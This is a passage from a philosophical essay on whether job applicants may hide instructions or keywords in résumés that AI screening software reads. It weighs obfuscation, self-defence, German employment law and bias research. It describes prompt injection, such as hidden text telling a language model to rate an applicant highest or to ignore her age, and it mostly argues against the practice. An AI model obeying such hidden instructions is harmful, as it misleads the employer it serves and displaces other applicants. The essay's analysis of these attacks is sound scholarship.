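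The futurist David Brin (2015), in an essay also titled *Obfuscation*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that false data ruins the internet for everyone and that hiding has never kept the powerful in check. He would rather expose them, as people do when they film the police. Brin also objects that elites will always obfuscate better than ordinary people. Selinger (2015), in *Internet Privacy*, replies that volunteers can build good tools and give them away, but he also wants people to consider less murky methods, such as pseudonyms and privacy settings. Dana would find Brin's remedy hard to use, since she cannot film the software as it ranks her.

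### Does the argument cover hidden instructions?

The premises about power fit Dana well. She cannot see how the software works, it can keep her from earning a wage, and avoiding every employer that uses AI could hurt her more than giving up a search engine would. But those premises support interfering with surveillance, which a hidden instruction does not do.

Someone who uses TrackMeNot wants to stop a company from drawing conclusions about her, while an applicant who hides an instruction wants the employer to draw a particular one. Noise alone would not help Dana. If she filled her résumé with random skills from nursing to welding, the software would have trouble telling what she did for a living and would probably rank her near the bottom. A search engine can answer questions without knowing anything about the user, but an employer rejects applicants it knows nothing about. To help her,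 hidden text has to raise her score, so it can't be just noise.

Some obfuscation benefits the people who do it. Shoppers who swap loyalty cards confuse the supermarket's records and still get their discounts. But the supermarket gives the discount to anyone with a card, while an employer tries to give the job to the best applicant.

Howe and Nissenbaum draw a similar line when they answer the charge that AdNauseam commits click fraud. In click fraud, a website's owner arranges false clicks on the ads on its own pages so that advertisers will pay it. AdNauseam's clicks don't reflect interest either, but its users make no money from them. An applicant who hides an instruction to get a salary is closer to the fraudster, because both fake the signal that the other side is paying for. Wanting money doesn't explain the difference, since every applicant wants a salary.

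The burden also falls on different people. TrackMeNot uses a little of the search company's server time and leaves other people's results alone, whereas a successful injection can take an interview away from another applicant. Injection therefore fails the test of leaving others no worse off. It does better on availability, because tips circulate on social media.

Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that when obfuscation exposes other people to more surveillance, we should blame the predator, not the prey that runs faster. That makes sense for tracking, which a company can stop, but an employer with three interviews to offer has to turn somebody down. In another of the book's examples, obfuscation harmed a competitor. Uber employees in New York ordered cars from a rival, Gett, and cancelled shortly before they arrived. The drivers lost time and fares, and Uber then offered them money to switch.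 Few people would excuse Uber on the grounds that Gett was also trying to win.

The argument for obfuscation also assumes that people did not ask for the judgement they are resisting. A person who uses a search engine wants web pages, not an assessment of her character. Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that information should flow in ways that suit the setting where people share it. In Zuckerman's example, telling a librarian which books you want doesn't mean you have agreed to tell a marketer. But Dana sent the hospital her résumé so that it could judge whether she would be a good payroll manager. When it does so, it uses the information for the purpose she intended.

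Dana could reply that she had little choice because she needs a job. Douglas partly supports this reply. If someone will lend you a phone for an emergency call only in exchange for your gold watch, he wrongs you, and Douglas suggests that blocking advertisements on an essential website may be a defence against a similar wrong. The excuse doesn't extend to luxuries, since a yacht's high price doesn't entitle anyone to steal it. A job is more like the phone than the yacht, but asking applicants to show that they can do the work is hardly an unfair condition. Douglas also expects people to turn off their ad blockers for websites that clearly treat visitors well, whereas an applicant who hides the same instruction in every résumé treats fair and unfair employers alike.

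Brunton and Nissenbaum tell obfuscators to look for less harmful methods, and Dana also has one. She can put any true keyword in plain view.

### What applicants do that resembles obfuscation

The argument works better when an employer tries to learn things that are none of its business. If Dana leaves out her graduation year, the omission serves the same purpose as obfuscation, although it removes data instead of adding it. She could also summarise her early career as "various office jobs" instead of listing posts going back to the 1980s. Brunton and Nissenbaum treat deliberately vague language as a close relative of obfuscation. Her summary is true and visible, and it makes her age harder to guess without exaggerating her ability.

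Interfering with surveillance outside the application would be a closer match. Suppose a screening company collects applicants' Facebook activity to guess their temperament. Dana never submitted that activity for assessment. She could use Go Rando, a browser extension that chooses her emotional reactions to Facebook posts at random. The company would learn less about her moods, and the hospital could still judge her payroll experience as it judges everyone else's. Carlos could hardly complain of losing an advantage he was entitled to. The tactic might still fail if the company treated a confusing profile as a bad sign.

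Giving a false date of birth on a form is harder to defend than leaving out a graduation year. Both keep Dana's age private, but the false date is a lie, and the employer may rely on it. Dana would need to show that the employer had no right to ask and that she could not safely leave the answer blank.

The most difficult case is a hidden request from Dana that the software leave her application unscored for a person to read. This is still prompt injection, but it resembles obfuscation because she is trying to escape a machine's judgement without dictating the result. However, if the recruiter has time to read only 50 applications, Dana would take one of those places without competing for it. She could make the same request openly, and the recruiter could then decide whether to grant it and whether to offer the other applicants the same choice.

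## Unjust evaluators and unequal power

Dana can expect an open request to work only if the recruiter is fair-minded. Suppose instead that Dana is 58 and the hospital, which would rather not employ anyone over 50, has set its software to mark down older applicants. Many people who would condemn tricking a fair employer would feel differently about tricking this hospital.

### A model with three players

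Most computer science research on gaming models two players: an evaluator who wants accurate information and a decision subject who wants a good result. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) adds a third player, society (laws, regulators and public values), because an evaluator may have aims that society does not share. Helen Nissenbaum, who defends obfuscation, co-wrote the paper.

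The model treats a person's whole situation as a "state", described in enough detail to include how she acquired her abilities. It then defines four sets of states:

- *I*ₛ contains the states in which society would want her to pass.
- *I*ₑ contains the states in which the evaluator would want her to pass.
- *P* contains the states in which she does pass.
- *R* contains the states she can reach with the effort she can afford.

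She starts in one state and uses effort to move to another, so she can pass only if *R* and *P* overlap. In a good evaluation, *P* matches *I*ₛ, at least for the states people are likely to reach.

The main example, from Laufer and colleagues, is a deliberately exaggerated law firm that wants lawyers from wealthy families and looks for them by inviting applicants to play a round of golf during the interview visit. Some American law schools offer golf lessons, often aimed at women, because lawyers make useful contacts on the course. Leaving *R* aside, there are eight combinations. Dana's acts fit the same table if the hospital's aims and the strength of her rivals vary from row to row.

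| Would society want this person to pass? | Would the employer? | Does the person pass? | At the law firm | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong record, grew up playing golf | A fair hospital shortlists Dana after she rewords her experience |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same, but ill on the day | The software misses the meaning of "pay queries" |
| Yes | No | Yes | Strong record, learned golf at law school | A hospital that wants younger staff shortlists Dana because she left out her graduation year |
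| Yes | No | No | Strong record, no golf, few chances to network | She leaves the year in and the software marks her down |
| No | Yes | Yes | Weak record, networked over golf | A weaker applicant aged 30 gets an interview |
| No | Yes | No | The same, but fails a drug test | The weaker applicant fails a knockout question |
| No | No | Yes | Weak record, no golf, lies about experience | Dana displaces stronger applicants with a false certificate or a hidden instruction |
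| No | No | No | Weak record, no golf | Dana applies honestly and stronger applicants get the interviews |

The student who learned golf passes a test meant to exclude people like her, and society gets a good lawyer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that gaming may be justifiable in competitions "where the rules have not been designed in good faith". They add that society might even encourage gaming when an evaluator rewards things society does not value.

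This conclusion is reasonable for golf lessons, but it doesn't carry over easily to hidden text. The student learns to play, and the partners can watch her do it. If Dana is strong enough for the shortlist, a hidden instruction would put her in the same row as the student, because the columns record who passes and whose interests that serves, but not how they passed. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't settle the ethics by itself.

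The model also doesn't include Carlos. Whether society gains when Dana gets an interview depends partly on who loses it. Laufer and colleagues say that more players can be added, and in the case of hidden text, the other applicants are the obvious ones to add.

Laufer and colleagues' argument is more useful against the hospital's own complaint. They suggest that an evaluator might itself be engaging in manipulation when it hides its aims, as a college does if it uses "holistic review" to favour friends of its trustees. A hospital that advertises for the best payroll manager while secretly screening for youth has misled every older applicant, so it is in a poor position to demand that they be candid about their age.

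### How biased AI screening is

Researchers have found several kinds of bias in AI hiring, though not always in the same direction. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned social identities. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, and scored black men lower. At a given pass mark, the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

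Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. But their gaps favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men. A black man who read both papers would not know whether the software at a particular company was likely to help or hurt him. Both papers concern race and sex, so Dana can learn little from them about how such software would treat her age.

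Models may also favour writing that resembles their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, then used the same models as evaluators. With the quality of the content held constant, the major models preferred their own versions to the human ones, with a measured bias of 67% to 82%. Models were less consistent in preferring their own text to that of other models. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own text over LLaMA 3.3-70B's, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own.

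Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If someone who wrote her own had a 20% chance, an applicant who used the employer's model would have a chance of about 25% to 32%. The disadvantage was greatest in business fields such as accounting and sales. The simulations used models that newer ones have since overtaken, though Roy and colleagues' test of résumé order shows that irrelevant details sway current models too.

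Most of this bias does not meet the condition that the rules were designed in bad faith, because no employer wants to reward people for using a particular chatbot. In the three-player model, it is an error when the people who pass are not the ones the evaluator wants, and a sign of a bad aim when the evaluator wants something different from what society wants. An employer can still be to blame for an error it knows about and could easily reduce. Xu and colleagues reduced a model's preference for its own text over human writing by 17% to 63% by telling it to ignore where a résumé came from, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

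An applicant can also respond to this bias without hiding anything. Dana could ask a chatbot to polish her résumé and check that every line is still true. She might choose the wrong chatbot, and it is unfair that she needs one, but the recruiter and the software would see the same words.

### Is the employer powerful, unjust or just using AI?

People who defend hidden text often treat three complaints about employers as one, although each would justify something different. The complaints are that employers are powerful, that they are unjust and that they use AI themselves.

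An evaluator's power alone does little to justify manipulation. An examination board can decide whether a student becomes a doctor, and the student can neither inspect its marking nor easily go elsewhere, but few people would say this entitles her to cheat in a fair exam. A small café owner who is desperate for staff has little power over applicants, but she still wrongs Muslim applicants if she tells her software to reject them. Power matters because it limits what else a person can do. An applicant who has been out of work for a year may have to deal with a biased employer that someone with ten offers could walk away from. The information asymmetry that Brunton and Nissenbaum describe also limits an applicant's options, since she can't correct a mistake she never hears about.

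Injustice is a better reason, but it matters who suffers it. If the hospital's software unfairly marks down people with employment gaps, and Dana has none, the bias helps her. She would have grounds to complain on their behalf and perhaps to refuse to apply, but not to raise her own score, which would push those people down further.

The third complaint is Fame Razak's argument that if agencies may screen with AI, he may use a hidden prompt. The principle behind it is sound, since an employer that screens with a chatbot would be hypocritical to reject applicants for writing with one. But the principle supports using AI, not secretly interfering with the agencies' judgement, as Razak did. The agencies used AI to form their own judgement of him, and the equivalent on his side would be using it to compare job advertisements.

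An employer would be doing something comparable to the hidden prompt if it hid text in its advertisements so that applicants' AI assistants would recommend a low salary as generous. An applicant who then hid text in her reply could say that the company had no right to object. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff (2015) defends a similar principle for violence in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, arguing on grounds of reciprocity that culpable aggressors lose some rights that innocent aggressors keep. Even so, the company would have lost only its own rights, not Carlos's.

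Some employers don't mind being tricked. In HRreview's *Jobseekers use hidden AI prompts to trick recruitment systems*, the British recruiter Louis Taylor says he phoned an applicant whose hidden prompt he had found, and got an apology and a laugh. He said that some managers saw such prompts as a stroke of genius and others as deceit. An applicant who knew that the manager admired such prompts would have a much better excuse for using one.

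### The conditions for self-defence

The best defence of hidden text against an unjust employer treats it as a kind of self-defence. Harming people is normally wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes that almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts some exceptions. In its example, a jealous attacker is trying to kill someone who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. Philosophers disagree about the details, but four conditions are common:

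1. The defender faces a wrongful threat.
2. Defence is necessary, meaning that no less harmful response would work.
3. The harm is proportionate to the threat.
4. The harm falls on the person responsible for the threat.

The conditions apply to small harms as well as grave ones, as when someone pushes away a pickpocket. Losing an interview is far less serious than being killed, but an employer that rejects Dana for her age still wrongs her.

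Its responsibility may be slight, however. The hospital could have checked the software carefully before buying it and not known that it gave older people lower scores. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls someone in this position a minimally responsible threatener, who bears some responsibility for a wrongful threat without being culpable. The category includes people who reasonably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will not wrong anyone. If such people are liable to defensive harm at all, it seems fair for them to bear less of it than a deliberate wrongdoer. The hospital could hardly complain that Dana had hidden her age, but it could complain if she had tricked it into hiring someone who couldn't run a payroll.

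The necessity requirement is harder to meet. Dana can leave out her graduation year and describe her work in the employer's words, and she may have legal remedies, though these are often slow. A hidden instruction is necessary only if all such measures would fail and the instruction would succeed. The controls that Roy and colleagues tested stopped most hidden instructions from working.

Some applicants may not care whether the manipulation works. Someone who has sent off 200 applications without a reply might hide an instruction in the next one just to feel that she has stood up for herself. Philosophers discuss a more serious case, in which a victim who can't stop an attack resists to assert her honour. *Necessity and Liability* argues that honour cannot justify substantial unnecessary harm, and that a defender who wants to express something must show why harming people expresses it better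 than a harmless alternative. A frustrated applicant has harmless alternatives, such as sending the employer an angry letter.

An instruction to rate Dana highest also fails the test of proportion. The biases that An and colleagues measured could shift a person's chance of being hired by up to about three percentage points, while the instruction in the earlier ten-applicant example raised Dana's chance of an interview by 70 percentage points. The two figures measure different things, but the instruction is not limited to undoing the bias, because it moves her to the top whether the software has lowered her by one place or nine.

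Most injection fails the last condition, because Carlos has not threatened anybody. The encyclopedia describes two ways to justify harming someone. He may be liable to the harm, meaning that he has lost his right against it through his own conduct. Or the harm may be the lesser evil, as when somebody breaks a stranger's window to escape a fire. Carlos is not liable, and taking his interview is not the lesser evil, because he loses about as much as Dana gains.

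As with a software error, the exception is an interview Carlos would have got only because the software marked Dana down. The table assumes that the hospital deliberately marks down older applicants.

| What Dana does | Is it necessary? | Is it proportionate? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out her graduation year | Yes, if the software would use it | Yes | The hospital, and rivals who lose only what the bias gave them |
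| Gives a false date of birth | Only if she cannot leave the box empty | Yes, if it hides only her age | The same |
| Hides true keywords | No, she could show them | Perhaps, but they do not address the bias | Possibly applicants with better claims |
| Hides a request to ignore her age | Only if the software can work out her age anyway | Yes, if the request does nothing else | The hospital, and rivals who lose only what the bias gave them |
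| Hides an instruction to rate her highest | Rarely | No | Possibly applicants with better claims |

Dana's hidden request that the software ignore her age is the strongest case for instruction injection. Suppose she removes every date, but the software infers her age from her long list of employers. An open request might make matters worse by drawing attention to her age. With a hidden one, she would be asking the software to do only what a fair employer would already have told it to do. The request would still be covert, and she could not be sure the model would do exactly what she asked, but she would not be seeking an advantage over Carlos.

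Even if all four conditions are met, some philosophers would deny that what justifies defensive force also justifies defensive deceit. *Why deception is worse than coercion* points out that Kant defended coercion by the state but argued in his moral philosophy that all lying is wrong. Most people are less strict and would lie to a murderer about where his intended victim was hiding. German judges have accepted lying in a much less extreme case.

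### When German applicants may lie

In Germany, employers generally may not ask applicants about matters like pregnancy or religion. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency's *Work life accessibility* tells applicants that they need not answer discriminatory questions truthfully. A pregnancy ruling printed in the feminist law journal Streit (1993) traces this rule to a 1957 decision. According to a guide from TU Dresden, the rule protects even a pregnant woman whom the law temporarily bars from doing the job.

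A right to refuse to answer would not be enough. The lawyer Horst-Walter Bodenbach explains that an employer will treat silence as a yes, because a woman who was not pregnant would say so. A pregnant woman can therefore keep the secret only by lying. A teaching case from Universität Trier describes this as a right to lie that resembles self-defence. The comparison fits because the improper question is the wrongful threat, silence would not work, and the lie conceals only what the employer had no right to know.

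Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied the rule to a less sympathetic applicant in *6 AZR 339/11* (2012). An engineer who wanted to become a schoolteacher signed a form declaring that prosecutors had not investigated him in the past three years. In fact they had opened and dropped five cases, three of which he knew about. The state found out after hiring him and dismissed him for the false declaration.

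The court held that the dismissal was void. An employer may ask for personal information only if the job gives it a legitimate interest in the answer and the applicant's interest in secrecy does not outweigh that interest. A question about all closed investigations failed this test, partly because the man was still entitled to the presumption of innocence. The judges noted that the state could in principle have examined the facts behind the investigations and perhaps found him unsuitable to teach, but it had chosen to rely only on the lie.

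The permission is narrow. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 1071/12* (2014) protected a prison officer who had not disclosed an expunged conviction, but it also confirmed that an employer may cancel the contract if it asked a proper question and the false answer led it to hire the applicant. The Star's *It's OK to lie in job interviews... sometimes* (2024) gives the example of a cashier. An employer may ask her about convictions for property offences, but generally not whether she has a criminal record.

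The rule therefore does not support Dana's false certificate, since a hospital is entitled to ask about qualifications. It also does not support an instruction to rate her highest, which would interfere with the hospital's judgement of everything on her résumé. It gives some support to a false date of birth if the form demands one before the interview and the hospital has no good reason to ask so early. By analogy, it might also support the hidden request to ignore her age.

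### Removing racial cues from résumés

Many American job applicants hide facts, without lying, that employers might hold against them. For *Whitened Résumés*, Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016) interviewed 59 black and Asian students, and more than a third said they had removed or toned down racial cues in their applications. Some used a more typically white first name. Others left out work for a black student organisation or described it in vaguer terms.

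The researchers then sent 1,600 invented résumés to employers advertising entry-level jobs in 16 American cities. About 25% of the black applicants with whitened résumés got callbacks, compared with 10% of those whose résumés kept the racial cues. For Asian applicants, the figures were 21% and 11.5%. Employers that claimed to value diversity discriminated about as much as the others. In a separate experiment, people were less likely to whiten their résumés for such employers, so a reassuring advertisement could leave an honest applicant worse off.

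Whitening meets the self-defence conditions better than almost anything else an applicant can do. The threat of discrimination was real, and most of the harm from whitening fell on the employers responsible for that threat. A white applicant who lost an interview as a result had no right to the advantage that discrimination would have given him. Unlike injection, whitening usually makes the applicant look less accomplished. A student who deletes her presidency of a black students' association gives up evidence of leadership to be judged fairly on the rest of her résumé.

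By hiding part of her life, the student could still mislead a recruiter about her race, and a critic might object that this leaves the discrimination in place. But it would be odd to direct that objection mainly at her, since the employer's prejudice already harms her by leading her to hide it.

### What people owe one another under injustice

Someone might object that if the whole labour market is unjust, the people it treats worst may have no duty to respect any of its rules.

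In *Dark Ghettos* (2016), a book about poor black neighbourhoods in the United States, the philosopher Tommie Shelby distinguishes civic obligations, which people owe one another as members of a reasonably fair society, from natural duties, which they owe to everyone under any institutions. He argues that serious injustice can release its victims from some civic obligations, including some duties to obey the law, but not from natural duties such as the duty not to be cruel.

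On this view, a badly treated applicant may owe little respect to the conventions of the application form. Shelby's argument would largely answer the objection that employers expect people not to use hidden keywords. But the duty not to harm innocent people for one's own gain looks like a natural duty, and Carlos may be as poor as Dana and have faced worse discrimination.

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas goes further and argues that people sometimes have a duty to resist injustice. She also defends some "uncivil" disobedience, including covert and evasive acts, so she would not condemn hidden text just because it is hidden. Her argument fits acts that oppose an injustice or protect its victims. Dana's instruction might protect Dana, but it leaves the filter unchanged, and the applicant she displaces could be another 58-year-old.

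Jason Brennan's *When All Else Fails* (2018) argues that people may defend themselves against government officials on the same terms as against anyone else, using deceit and sabotage as well as force. If governments have no special immunity, a hospital's personnel department can hardly have one. But those terms still require the defense to be necessary and proportionate, so Brennan's argument gives a job applicant no new excuse for deceiving the hospital.

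### Judging one's own cause

If people were permitted to manipulate unjust evaluators, most of those who did so would have decided for themselves that the evaluator was unjust. Rejection hurts, and an applicant who has been rejected 60 times can easily conclude that the software is biased against her.

Even if people were fairly good at recognising injustice, many would get it wrong. Suppose 500 people apply for 50 interviews, and the software would reject 450 of them, including 20 who deserved an interview. If half of those 450 believe that it is biased against them, including all 20 who are right, 225 people will feel entitled to inject and about one in eleven will be correct. The other 205 will be trying to take places they have not earned, some of which will belong to people the software had judged accurately.

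Ordinary self-defence faces the same problem. A person under attack can't wait for a judge, so the law lets her act on her own judgement and examines it afterwards. Under the German rule, an applicant similarly decides on the spot that a question is improper, but a court can later apply a public test to the question, and she may lose the job if she was wrong. Hidden text is designed to prevent such an examination, because if it works, nobody else knows it was there. An applicant who keeps a copy and is willing to explain it afterwards is in a better position, though the explanation would persuade few employers.

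The objection applies to employers too. The hospital chooses the criteria, runs the software and decides who has cheated, and it has an interest in all three. Its belief that its filter is fair therefore deserves no more trust than Dana's suspicion that the filter is unfair. But the hospital's bias does not make Dana's judgement more accurate, and her mistakes would mostly harm other applicants.

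The German engineer could take his disagreement with the state through three courts, the first of which upheld his dismissal. He could do so because everyone knew what questions the form contained. Dana has never seen the hospital's criteria, so she doesn't know whether the hospital has asked her anything improper.

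## Secret criteria and the right to contest a decision

The hospital may seem to have no right to complain that Dana broke rules it wouldn't tell her. How far this excuses her depends on what she wasn't told and why. The hospital may not tell applicants that it uses an AI evaluator, or it may tell them but keep the criteria secret. It may also have no explanation to give, because nobody can trace how the software reached its ranking. These are all forms of opacity, which means that a decision subject cannot learn whether, how or on what grounds a system judged her.

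### What opacity excuses

Suppose Dana doesn't know that software will read her application. She writes in plain English for a human reader, and the software ranks her low because it misses the meaning of "pay queries". She has a fair complaint, since one line on the form mentioning the software would have let her choose other words or ask for a human reader. But her ignorance is a poor excuse for hidden text. A hidden instruction does nothing unless software reads it, so an applicant who adds one already suspects that an AI will read it. Her obligations to Carlos are also the same whether a person or software reads the applications first.

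Secret criteria give Dana a better excuse. Most people accept that nobody can be bound by a rule they had no way of knowing, and a government that kept its tax code secret could not fairly punish people for underpaying. But hiring involves both rules about scoring, such as how many points SQL is worth, and rules about conduct, such as whether applicants may invent certificates. Exam boards keep their questions secret until the day, and students still know that they mustn't copy. The hospital keeps its scoring secret, so it can't blame Dana for guessing what the software rewards and rewording her résumé to suit, but she still knows that the false certificate is forbidden. She might honestly be unsure whether she may add hidden keywords that are true of her, because few employers mention them, and an employer that objects to them could easily say so on the application form.

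If nobody can explain the ranking, the hospital's complaint that Dana interfered with a sound judgement is weaker. How much weaker depends on whether the judgement was sound. The hospital could check this without an explanation by asking experienced recruiters to assess a sample of résumés without seeing the scores, then comparing their assessments with the scores. If it has never checked, neither the hospital nor Dana knows whether her hidden text made the ranking worse.

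Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical when institutions say their software is inscrutable. The institution chose the software, and a model that people can follow often performs nearly as well. Even if nobody can follow the model, the institution can disclose what it built the model to predict and what data it used. They find it more suspicious when an institution hides something it could disclose than when it cannot explain a calculation, though they add that a designer might choose an inscrutable model even when a clearer one could do the same work.

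### What an applicant can infer from rejection

The secrecy gives Dana a grievance, but it also weakens her case for manipulation, because she needs to show that the evaluator is unfair without being able to see its criteria.

Her rejections are some evidence of bias, but weaker evidence than they feel like. Suppose 20 employers use the same software. If it is fair, an applicant as good as Dana has a 90% chance of rejection each time, because competition is stiff. If it is biased against older people, her chance of rejection is 95%. Assuming the decisions are independent, the chance of 20 rejections in a row is about 12% with fair software and about 36% with biased software. Her rejections therefore roughly triple the odds of bias. If she initially thought there was a 20% chance of bias, she should now put it at about 42%. She has good reason to demand an investigation, but the software is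 still probably fair.

Dana could reply that the employer created her ignorance and should not benefit from it. When a litigant destroys documents, courts sometimes presume that the documents would have hurt his case. It seems reasonable to apply a similar presumption to a secretive employer and require it to show that its filter is fair. But Carlos kept nothing secret, so the presumption supports only responses that burden the hospital rather than him, such as a demand for reasons or a complaint to a regulator.

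### When publishing the criteria would help people game them

Employers often say that they keep criteria secret because applicants would otherwise game them. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases this danger only if four conditions hold:

1. The proxy, the measurable feature that stands in for the quality the employer wants, is loose enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change in their favour.
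3. Changing them costs less than the likely benefit.
4. The change raises a person's score without making her more suitable or giving a truer picture of her.

Their example is a charity that wants staff who are devoted to community service. If it looks for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone without that devotion would volunteer for about 2,600 hours. If it accepts a single ten-hour stint, many people will volunteer just to get the job. But that rule was already a poor sign of devotion, because people also volunteer to impress a university or to complete a court sentence.

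They conclude that good proxies are usually hard to game. The exceptions are proxies whose link to the quality they stand for is accidental and can be undone by people. In their example, police identify gang members by watching who enters the gang's secret hideout. This works almost perfectly until the gang finds out and meets somewhere else.

A résumé filter that counts phrases fails this test badly, since a phrase is a loose proxy for a skill and takes almost no effort to add. Publishing the list of phrases would help people who hide text, although much of the list is probably in the job advertisement already. But an applicant who hides an instruction telling a language model to rate her highly doesn't need to know whether SQL would raise her score, so keeping the criteria secret gives the employer almost no protection against her. Employers should fix their software to guard against hidden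 instructions, and check that recruiters can see the phrases it counts.

### How fear of gaming can protect the employer

Cofone and Strandburg treat the dispute over secrecy as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) who cannot easily monitor it. A government agency is clearly an agent of the public. They extend the idea to private employers and lenders because laws such as those against discrimination give these firms duties to the public. Readers who think a firm answers mainly to its owners will find this unconvincing. Cofone and Strandburg don't try to settle how far the duties go, but their main point assumes only that an employer's interests can differ from those of the people it judges.

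Suppose the hospital has 500 applicants, 100 of whom could do the job well, and it wants to interview 50. If the software wrongly rejects 40 of the 100, the hospital can still fill its interviews with good people and may never notice. If the software wrongly lets in 40 unsuitable people, the recruiter will waste days and complain. So the hospital has a reason to pay for fewer wrongful acceptances but little reason to worry about wrongful rejections, even if most of the people wrongly rejected are older. Amazon once used data from its own past hiring to develop software for screening CVs, and the software systematically disadvantaged women. Cofone and Strandburg observe that automation in that case moved discretion from the people who chose staff to the people who chose the data.

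An employer in this position benefits from secrecy whether or not applicants would game the criteria, and fear of cheating is a more respectable reason to give than a wish to hide how little it spent on the system. Cofone and Strandburg therefore look for mismatches between what an institution says and what it tolerates. If its system already accepts many unsuitable people, the institution evidently doesn't mind that kind of mistake very much, so its fear of gaming is hard to believe. If the system accepts few unsuitable people but rejects many good applicants, the fear is more plausible. But honest applicants then also have more errors to correct, so disclosure would do more good.

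They accept that keeping a proxy secret may sometimes be best for society, when the proxy is of middling quality and a better one would cost too much. Even then, they would not let the institution decide whether to keep it secret.

### Published rules in the Kenyan experiment

How much accuracy an institution loses by publishing its rules is partly an empirical question. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) with smartphone users in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented them from lending money, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren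 et al., 2020), reports 1,557 participants.

In the first stage, the researchers measured how easily people could change each habit. They offered small payments for single actions, such as sending more texts, and recorded the response. Their model assumes that the cost of changing a habit rises with the square of the change. If a rule pays *β* for each action, and *c* measures how hard the action is to fake, a person who would naturally do *x* will instead do

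*x*\* = *x* + *β*/*c*.

She stops there because one more action would cost her more than it earned. The estimated *c* was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. In the model, a typical person paid half a US cent per action would send about 14 extra texts but make only one extra call.

An ordinary prediction method chooses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour, *x*. The team's "strategy-robust" method chooses the weights that best fit *x*\*, the behaviour it expects once people know the rule. Gaming causes trouble mainly because some people find it easier than others. If everybody added the same 14 texts, the designers could subtract 14 from each total. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as people at the 10th, so a high count could reflect either a high income or skill at faking one. When predicting income,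 the robust method cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, dropped incoming texts and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to an ordinary or a robust rule, and either showed them the rule or kept it secret. Those who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed what each change would earn. The typical error across all the characteristics the app tried to guess was as follows:

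| Rule | Error when secret | Error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The published robust rule had an error 9.3% above that of the secret ordinary rule, so the robust design removed about 59% of the error that publishing added. The robust rule performed about 11% worse when published than when secret. These estimates are rough, and the true value of the 9.3% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The 2020 version put it at around 8%.

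Secrecy worked to some extent. When people had to guess the rule, most of the measured changes in their behaviour were in the wrong direction. When they could see it, three-quarters were in the direction it rewarded, although few of the individual changes were statistically significant. An employer is therefore right to say that openness has a drawback, but the size of that drawback depends partly on how well the employer has designed its rule.

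The experiment differs considerably from hiring. Its rules used at most three habits, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in people's incomes, so the researchers were protecting a weak predictor. The idea extends fairly easily to data injection. Because hidden phrases are so easy to add, a robust filter would give them almost no weight and rely on things that are harder to fake, such as a skills test or a licence the employer has checked. The idea doesn't extend to instruction injection, which can change how the software applies the rule.

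### What an employer could safely reveal

An employer can disclose some information about its system without disclosing everything. Cofone and Strandburg would start with the system's "error profile", which is how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people in different groups. Suppose the hospital reported that its software rejected 10% of well-qualified applicants under 50 and 40% of those over 50. Applicants couldn't use that information to raise their scores, but Dana would learn that her suspicion was justified, and a regulator would know what to investigate.

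Overall accuracy can hide such a gap. In one of their examples, a system is right 90% of the time overall, but about 97% of the time for one group and only 65% for another. Those figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22% of applicants.

They would also have institutions reveal where their data came from, whom the data represent, what the system tries to predict and when not to use it. More sensitive details could go to an independent auditor, a government agency or a court that orders the parties to keep them confidential. A union might inspect a system on behalf of applicants. Each of these go-betweens may have its own interests, as an auditor does if the employer pays its fees.

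Employers will find it hard to estimate their errors because they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, and they argue that an institution unable to estimate its errors has already failed a minimum standard. An employer can at least count how many people it accepts from each group. But Cofone and Strandburg go too far in saying that it is reasonable to conclude a system is unbiased if its error profiles match across groups. If the hospital judged its software against the opinions of managers who disliked hiring older people, the software could reproduce their prejudice and still appear equally accurate for everyone.

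### Explanations in European law

Recourse is an open way to have a decision explained, corrected or reversed. Whether people have it affects whether manipulation is ever necessary, since it is hard to defend hiding an instruction to the AI system if writing a letter would have achieved the same result.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. An organisation may make them in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but it must then usually let her put her case to a human and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

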